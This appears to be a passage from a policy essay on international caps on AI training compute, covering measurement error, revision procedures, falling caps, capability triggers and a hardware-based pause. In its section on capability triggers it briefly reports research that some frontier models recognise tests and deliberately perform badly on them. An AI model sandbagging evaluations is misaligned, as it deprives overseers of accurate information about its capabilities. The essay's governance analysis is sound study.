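A compute cap would need a measurable quantity, an agreed margin of error and a rule for readings close to the line. Suppose verifiers can estimate a run's compute to within a factor of two, and the cap is 10^25 FLOP. A lawful run at the cap could give a reading of 2 × 10^25. To avoid accusing an honest developer, the parties would treat only higher readings as violations. But a run of 4 × 10^25 could also give a reading of 2 × 10^25, so they could be sure of catching only runs more than four times the cap.

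If the estimate of a run's compute can be wrong by a factor of e either way, the smallest run sure to be caught is e^2 times the cap. Negotiators who wanted to be sure of catching any run above 10^26 FLOP would set the cap at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP with an error factor of two, but at about 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP with an error factor of 1.3. Developers would therefore have a reason to help improve the measurements, because the parties could allow larger runs without taking more risk.

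The 1974 negotiators also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would lead to consultations but would not count as violations, because weapon designers could not predict a bomb's yield exactly. An AI developer has less excuse for a breach, since it can count operations as a run proceeds and stop before the limit. A rule for compute would mainly have to deal with verifiers' errors. For example, if a reading fell within the margin of error, the rule could require the developer to open more of its records without treating it as guilty.

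### Whether being verifiable justifies a cap

A cap that nobody can check restrains only those who would have obeyed it anyway, so governments have a reason to prefer a cap they can verify to a lower one they can't. If inspectors could reliably find violations of a 10^25 FLOP cap but not of a 10^24 FLOP cap, the choice between the two would no longer be arbitrary. Governments could accept this reason for choosing the higher cap even if they disagreed about superintelligence.

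A verifiable cap would prevent a catastrophe only if it were below the amount of compute at which training becomes dangerous. Suppose inspectors can reliably detect runs above 10^25 FLOP, and training becomes dangerous at 10^27. Any cap between those figures would be enforceable and safe. Lower caps could not be reliably verified, but verifiability would not determine which cap within the range to choose. If training becomes dangerous at 10^24, the lowest verifiable cap is ten times too high. Governments would still have a good reason to comply with it, but it would falsely reassure them about the risk.

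What monitors can detect also depends partly on political choices. A state that wants a high cap can refuse inspections and then argue that a lower cap is unverifiable. Daley warns of a related tactic, where opponents of an agreement treat every conceivable way to evade it as proof that it cannot be verified. The other parties should ask what access would make a lower cap verifiable before accepting that a cap is as low as monitoring allows.

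Negotiators could also limit a different quantity that is easier to check. Satellite images, for instance, reveal more about a site's capacity than about the compute used in any one run. The naval powers made a similar choice in 1922 when they limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. The British Admiralty thought there could be "no real doubt as to the facts" about the ships' number and guns. Britain and the other powers never agreed on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspections.

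A limit on the number of chips at each site would be easier to verify than a cap on training compute, but it would be a worse proxy for danger because it would also restrict companies that use large clusters only to serve existing models. Developers might also avoid the limit by splitting a training run across several sites. Verifiability can therefore give regulators a reason to choose one number over nearby ones, but it can also make the choice of what to count more arbitrary.

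### Beginning with little monitoring

A process-first agreement can start before the parties know how to measure a training run, because working out how to measure it can be part of the process. Nuclear testing again provides a precedent. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could detect underground tests together. The group designed a worldwide exchange of seismic data and ran large trials in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. Governments negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, could therefore base its monitoring system on methods that scientists from rival states had already tested.

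Daley sees the group as evidence that joint technical work can precede political agreement, but he considers 20 years far too long for AI. He proposes short rounds of testing in which government agencies, laboratories and chip makers would find out what each monitoring system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. The group had no authority over nuclear tests, and the nuclear powers kept conducting them for most of its existence. The 1996 treaty has still not entered into force.

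In AI talks, the parties might be unable to tell whether others were racing in the meantime. They could see new data centres but not whether a company was using an existing one for an enormous run. Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival is racing at 30 per cent. If interim monitoring would detect a race with 40 per cent probability and finds nothing in the first year, the government should lower its estimate to

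(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7) ≈ 0.20

or 20 per cent. With a 90 per cent chance of detection, the estimate would fall to about 4 per cent. A government that would start racing at any estimate above 10 per cent would hold back in the second case but not in the first. The weaker monitoring might keep the talks going without keeping the parties from racing.

Information sharing also carries more risk when the limit comes later. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that gives up arming and accepts inspection gets a better settlement of its disputes in return. In an agreement on AI, the main return would be a limit on its rival. Under a process-first agreement, a state might reveal its secrets and never get that limit. The first declarations would therefore have to be modest, perhaps covering only the location and capacity of large sites. Each party could then work out the most its rivals might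 be doing, but not what they were actually doing. Daley's bargain would give the parties an immediate return if they valued the warning for its own sake.

A cap on training runs is also hard to enforce until inspectors can measure the runs accurately. But the United States could accuse the Soviet Union of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests and demand better measurements. If two states have agreed only to negotiate, either can train the largest model in history during the talks without breaking the agreement. A rough numerical limit can therefore be useful even before states can enforce it precisely.

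### The objection that AI cannot be counted

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a 2026 paper from the American think tank the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg reject both designs. They argue that "count-and-cap" methods suit weapons, while AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on chips, factories, energy and talent. One model can draft a legal brief, a phishing campaign and a protein design on the same day, and inspectors would see no change in inventory. They also expect China to cheat while American courts enforce the rules at home. They want the United States to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access instead. They say that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section making the general-purpose argument, and that they edited it.

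Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, accept much of the premise behind the objection that AI is too general-purpose to limit. They compare AI to electricity and think a ban on all its military uses is unworkable. But they note that governments once restricted poison gas and submarines without trying to stop the spread of chemistry or engines, and they list limits on computing hardware as one way to verify an AI agreement. The objection is much weaker against a training cap than against limits on how states use AI, because a cap applies before the model exists and inspectors don't need to know whether the model is writing a brief or a phishing message. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour when a technology can't be inspected, but they concede that states could then respond only after the damage was done.

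Dodge and Hochberg's alternative, an embargo, also depends on controlling chips. As evidence that nobody could enforce a treaty, they cite an alleged scheme in Singapore to disguise the destination of servers containing restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought access to such chips through cloud services. The same leaks weaken an embargo, but it still slows a rival if it stops most of the chips. A cap leaves less room for leaks, because the other parties need to know whether the missing chips are enough for one forbidden run.

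Detecting a violation does not guarantee enforcement. Between the wars, other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing effective about it. Coe and Vaynman claim that sufficient monitoring removes the need for trust, but this assumes that a state caught cheating will lose something. Daley adds that finding a run after the developer has finished and copied the model is too late to count as a warning. He therefore wants monitoring during training, a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious runs, and penalties agreed in advance, such as extra inspections or the suspension of market access.

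## Interim caps with a procedure for changing them

Two states that disagree about when to set a numerical limit can adopt an interim cap that binds immediately and give a body the power to change it. They still defer at least one decision, such as the conditions for raising the cap, its future level or what to count.

### Finke's reversal of the Vienna model

Finke studies how a limit on training should end, whereas most drafters have concentrated on how it should begin. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have accepted a compute cap like the one in the MIRI draft, that a few weaker states stay outside, and that no party can switch off another's chips. Under these assumptions, a government that broke the agreement would mainly risk its reputation.

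Finke uses the term "relaxation condition" for anything that lets the parties raise the cap. He surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found rules for a state that wants to leave early, but no criteria for ending a treaty because it had achieved its purpose.

His design reverses the order of the Vienna Convention, which left the limits for later. The cap binds from the first day, and the parties defer the conditions for relaxing it. A new organisation would write those conditions while the cap was in force and could observe how the restrictions affected safety research.

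Finke judges a condition by four criteria, in order of importance. The first is accuracy, meaning that the condition should track the real level of risk even when companies with money at stake try to satisfy it only on paper. The second is sovereignty, since a government that changes its mind about AI needs a plausible way out. The third is verifiability, or how easily all parties can tell whether the condition holds, and the fourth is precedent in earlier treaties. He bases this ranking on the assumptions that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect large economic gains from it. A government that feared AI less would give accuracy less weight.

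| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
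| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition the parties specify later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These ratings are one author's judgement, and some are debatable. For instance, Finke rates the precedent for having no condition as low in his text but medium in his table.

A fixed time limit on the cap is easy to verify, but AI may be no safer when it expires, and developers who expected the cap to lapse could spend the final months preparing a huge training run. If the cap ended after a period without incidents, that record would be weak evidence about what would happen without the cap, and anyone who wanted to keep it could cause an incident on purpose. If the cap ended when a global project was formed, a state whose membership was essential could keep the cap in place by refusing to join.

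Only preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, gets a high rating for accuracy, but it is hard to define. A council of experts could estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement, but governments might not accept its estimate or might care more about unemployment. The council could instead judge narrower questions, such as whether paid testers can make a capable model produce harmful output. Finke cites a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours on a model and none of them defeated its safeguards in all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people defeated them in all ten within five days. The model would have met a condition that required 3,000 hours of testing, so negotiators who defer the conditions will still have to choose numbers later.

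### Five years, two years and four months

During the five years of Finke's agreement, the new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the caps, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society, and the parties would have to agree to them. If the parties could not agree by the end of the five years, they could use the two-year extension or let the agreement lapse. A party could leave earlier on four months' notice, but it would have to cite extraordinary events. Finke would drop this right to leave early if no state outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

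Of the three figures, only the notice period is derived from evidence. It is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. About 28 per cent of the 86 agreements in a study Finke cites have a notice period no longer than this. But he also reports that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months, so if a run at the cap needed a site that large, the same reasoning would support a year's notice. A run at the MIRI cap takes about 1,000 H100s for a month, and an outsider might not need to build anything to do it. The notice period should therefore change when the cap does.

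Finke gives no reason for choosing five years or two. His precedents had longer terms. The 1991 START treaty had a term of 15 years with possible five-year extensions, and its successor, New START, had a term of ten years with one extension of up to five. AI changes faster than missiles, which is a reason for a shorter term but not for five years in particular. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short.

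The arbitrary deadline matters because Finke describes a procedure for raising the cap but none for lowering it, so the deadline determines how far the cap loosens as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls 3^5 = 243-fold in five years. A training run at a cap of 10^26 FLOP would then match a 2.4 × 10^28 FLOP run using the original methods. With the extension, the factor would be 3^7 = 2,187. Finke expects AI to keep improving under a fixed cap, so his plan needs a way to lower the cap.

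A government that dislikes the cap can also exploit the deadline by rejecting every proposed condition, refusing the extension and waiting for the agreement to end. If the cap instead stayed in force until the parties agreed, the government that wanted it most could refuse every condition and keep it forever. Finke suggests that the agreement of a chosen subset of the parties could be enough, which would weaken both tactics but bind some states to a decision they opposed.

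The lack of reasons for five years and two weakens the figures more than the design. Negotiators could replace the five-year term with one based on how long they expect the cap to remain useful.

### The MIRI draft's power of revision

The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date and leaves open the exact conditions for lifting the restrictions. It concentrates on how to change the thresholds in the meantime. The agreement's technical body would test models trained within the limits to learn what a given amount of compute could now achieve. Its director-general could then propose new thresholds to the executive council of the United States and China.

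All proactive Executive Council decisions "require consensus among members", and without it "the proposed changes are not adopted". Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. The director-general can make a thirty-day emergency change without the council if "inaction poses a security risk". The same power applies to the size limit for unmonitored chip clusters and the boundaries of forbidden research.

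No parliament has to ratify such a change, so the procedure could be very fast. But the other parties have no vote. Although they can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, the council can amend even the main text by itself. For most countries, the revised number would therefore lack authority, just as a number dictated by two powers at the start would.

Scher and colleagues argue that the consensus rule protects the thresholds from short-term pressure to relax them, but the rule also makes them harder to tighten. If better methods spread despite the ban on research and the director-general cut the cap from 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, either the United States or China could restore the old cap after thirty days by withholding its approval. A fixed cap becomes looser as methods improve, so a veto over any change favours the side that wants more training.

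Negotiators could reverse the default for reductions, so that a cut proposed by the technical body would stand unless both governments rejected it. World Trade Organization members follow a similar rule in trade disputes, adopting a panel's ruling unless one side appeals or all members, including the winner, agree to reject it. The United States and China might refuse to give a technical body that much power, but the rule would stop either of them from blocking a cut alone.

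Scher and colleagues set much stricter exit terms than Finke. A state must give 12 months' notice and use that time to move its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment out of the country, or disable them permanently. Finke wants to keep withdrawal possible because governments may not sign otherwise, while Scher and colleagues want to stop a state from leaving and then starting to train. Their rule works only if the departing state cooperates or other states are willing to force it to comply.

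### The Montreal adjustment procedure

The adjustment procedure in Article 2 of the Montreal Protocol lets the parties change the amount and timing of reductions for chemicals already on the protocol's lists without each state having to ratify the change. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. The parties must try to reach consensus. If they failed, the 1987 text allowed them "as a last resort" to adopt the change by "a two-thirds majority vote of the Parties present and voting", provided that majority represented at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. The decision is "binding on all Parties", including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the parties receive notice.

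The consumption requirement protected the largest users of CFCs. In 1990 the parties agreed to replace it with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest. In practice they have made adjustments by consensus, though a government that knows it could lose a vote has a reason to compromise.

The parties can add new chemicals only by amendment, not by adjustment, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. At their London meeting in June 1990, the parties used both procedures. The adjustment that ended production of the original five CFCs took effect in March 1991. The amendment that added other chemicals, including carbon tetrachloride, entered into force in August 1992.

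A similar division for AI would let the parties lower a FLOP cap quickly, but they would need a slower amendment to count inference or to limit chips instead of FLOP. It would therefore help much more with keeping the cap up to date than with the objection that compute is a poor proxy. Reviews would also need to be more frequent than under the ozone treaty, whose parties must review the science at least every four years. If methods improved threefold each year, a compute cap would become 81 times looser over four years.

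The voting rule would be harder to copy. If any change needed the votes of countries with half the world's AI chips, the United States could probably block it. The statistician William Fithian told Nautilus that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Requiring separate majorities of countries with and without frontier developers would not remove the problem, because if only the United States and China had frontier developers, a majority of that group would require both. In the ozone talks, dozens of governments had comparable stakes, so none of them was indispensable.

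### A cap that falls every year

The parties can also write future reductions into the agreement, so that nobody has to win a vote each time. If the cap starts at C₀ and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, the cap after t years should be

C₀ / g^t

Suppose the parties start with a cap of 10^26 FLOP and divide it by three each year. The table shows how many H100s a developer would need to complete a run at the cap in 30 days, assuming each chip runs at 40 per cent of peak speed and draws about 1 kilowatt.

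| Years after the start | Cap | H100s needed | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 96,500 | 97 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 32,200 | 32 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10,700 | 11 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3,600 | 3.6 MW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 1.2 MW |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 400 | 0.4 MW |

If the estimate of progress is right, a run at the cap produces about the same capability in every row but becomes much easier to hide. Scher and colleagues consider a site with 100,000 such chips easy to find and one with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Satellites can reliably find ordinary data centres down to about 10 MW. The cap is close to that limit after two years and well below it a year later.

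The time until inspectors lose sight of a run at the cap is

t = log10(n₀ / n) / log10(g)

where n₀ is the number of chips needed at the start and n is the smallest site that inspectors can find. With n₀ at 96,500, n at 10,000 and g at 3, this gives about two years. If inspectors learned to find sites of 1,000 chips, they would gain another two years. But if methods improved tenfold a year, the original two years would shrink to one, and better detection would add only one more.

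A higher starting cap would also delay the point at which runs became too small to find, but it would let developers train more dangerous models throughout. Leaving the cap at 10^26 would not avoid the problem either. Inspectors could detect breaches more easily, but only because dangerous runs would have become lawful.

The difficulty is mainly with hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a cheat who needs fewer chips can more easily divert them in transit, although they don't think chip tracking stops working at any particular cluster size. The parties should therefore register chips before the cap gets low, while large sites are still the main concern.

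They also have to choose g in advance. If they assume a threefold yearly improvement and the true figure is tenfold, the cap will be about 11 times too high after two years. If they make the opposite mistake, the cap will be about 11 times too low and will forbid a lot of harmless research. Published estimates range even more widely, so under an automatic formula, much of the argument about the cap becomes an argument about g.

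### Rules borrowed from banking

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a way to keep some judgement in a moving threshold. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have been able to require banks to hold more capital when lending grows unusually fast, and to relax the requirement later. For AI systems that companies use internally, Mehta proposes similarly adjustable requirements for extra testing, audits, network isolation and slower deployment. These requirements don't cap training, but treaty parties could revise a cap in the same way.

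Mehta argues for moving thresholds because tighter rules during a surge in capabilities would reduce the pressure to race, and because companies would find it harder to plan a model just below a moving threshold. A public index would measure how fast the leading companies' systems were becoming more capable. Regulators would have to respond to the index in public and give reasons, but they would decide whether to change the rules, an arrangement he calls "guided discretion". For a training cap, this would let the parties correct a bad estimate of progress before the error built up over several years.

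The index has its own problems. One of its main inputs is a model's training compute multiplied by scores from 0 to 1 for its autonomy and its reach. Mehta measures these scores relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems of the time. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP scores 0.8 for autonomy and 0.5 for reach, which gives a product of 4 × 10^25. If a rival then releases a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader, the first model's autonomy score falls to 0.4 and the product to 2 × 10^25, although the model is as dangerous as before. A relative score may suit a regulator watching the whole industry, but a limit meant to prevent a catastrophe needs an absolute score.

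Companies would also have a reason to manipulate the measurements. Mehta notes that banks reduced their capital requirements by choosing favourable assumptions in their own risk models. International banking rules now limit the benefit by setting a floor at 72.5 per cent of the figure from a standard calculation. AI companies know more than anyone else about their own improvements in training methods, and under a falling cap they would gain by reporting slower progress.

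Mehta adds that rules which visibly relax in calm periods are more likely to survive a change of government. This may be true, but relaxing in calm periods suits a training cap badly. The danger of a banking crisis can recede when lending slows, whereas developers keep the methods they already have when AI research slows, so a run that was too dangerous last year is still too dangerous.

### Triggers based on what AI can do

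A limit defined by capability would not need yearly corrections for better algorithms. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) describes one version for companies. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They resume once the capability has been analysed and adequate precautions are in place.

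In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues focus on AI systems that automate AI research. Under their plan, if the US government needed to slow development, it would first specify the level of automation likely to pose severe risks. It would then give companies that crossed that level incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues propose this as American policy rather than a treaty, and they are not certain that slowing development would do more good than harm. They want the government to prepare anyway, because it could not carry out the plan without better information.

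The companies hold most of that information. Fist and colleagues discuss two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2026 that would make some of it available. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports on catastrophic risks from the internal use of frontier models, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover an internal model that shows, without prompting, that it can "materially accelerate" advanced AI research. Two rival governments could argue for years about what "materially" means. If they replaced it with a number, such as half of all research tasks, they would again face the charge that the line is arbitrary.

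The threshold's observability is a bigger problem than its wording. A power meter can help show that a cluster is training a model, but not whether a person or another model designed the experiment. Inspectors would have to rely on company records, interviews and tests. According to research that Mehta cites, some frontier models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it, so a model might cross the threshold without anyone noticing.

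A capability trigger also comes too late to prevent a dangerous model from being trained, which matters most if someone steals the weights. *The Closing Window* points out that governments would have to monitor even small clusters if those could run a catastrophically dangerous model. The parties could reduce this risk by keeping a compute cap that drops at once when a model fails a capability test. The agreement would then use the test as evidence of danger without depending on it alone.

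### Stopping the production of training chips

Governments can avoid choosing a FLOP figure by temporarily stopping all frontier training. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests such a pause in the US until rules for resuming training are ready. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. A pause draws a clear line between some training and none, but under an international agreement, inspectors would still have to distinguish training from serving on the same chips.

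In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed building that distinction into the hardware. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA de vanguardia*, by three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, describes a "hardwired pause". Mint published the article in English. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and produce inference-only chips instead. Some of these would have the structure and weights of an approved model built into the circuits, so their owners could not practically use them to train another. As production grew, governments would phase out the older chips. Scientists might still use training-capable chips in internationally governed facilities for declared, transparent research.

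The proposal relies on bottlenecks in the chip supply chain, including a single German firm, Zeiss, that makes the mirrors for ASML's lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten also think halting chip production is feasible, but treat it as a last resort if the parties can't track new chips. Scher and colleagues would stop production only at factories that inspectors can't monitor, and would let the executive council limit total yearly output.

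A halt in production doesn't affect chips that already exist. Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that the pause might fail without a sufficiently complete census of them. Fithian told Nautilus that owners leave long paper trails, partly because businesses deduct the expensive equipment from their taxes. He also thinks the scale of training would make cheating hard. By his estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips.

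According to the proposal, the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. A pause that long would require efficiency to improve very slowly. If the number of chips needed to match a given model fell threefold each year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about two after ten years. For the run to still need 10,000 chips by then, the yearly improvement could be no more than about 1.26-fold, because 1.26^10 is roughly 10. A shortage of training chips would slow research into better methods, but nobody knows whether it would slow progress that much. The parties would probably need to restrict research as well, or accept a shorter pause.

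The plan is also unequal because it would preserve the American advantage in existing training chips until governments had phased those chips out. Current frontier developers could also become privileged monopolists, according to the paper. Regulators could control their prices, and China might gain from access to approved models, but both would need further negotiation.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if an agreement collapsed after the parties had destroyed both the chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to recover. Under a hardwired pause, the factories would still be making advanced inference chips, so their owners could probably go back to making training chips much sooner. Inspectors would therefore have to keep watching the factories long after the last old training chip was gone.
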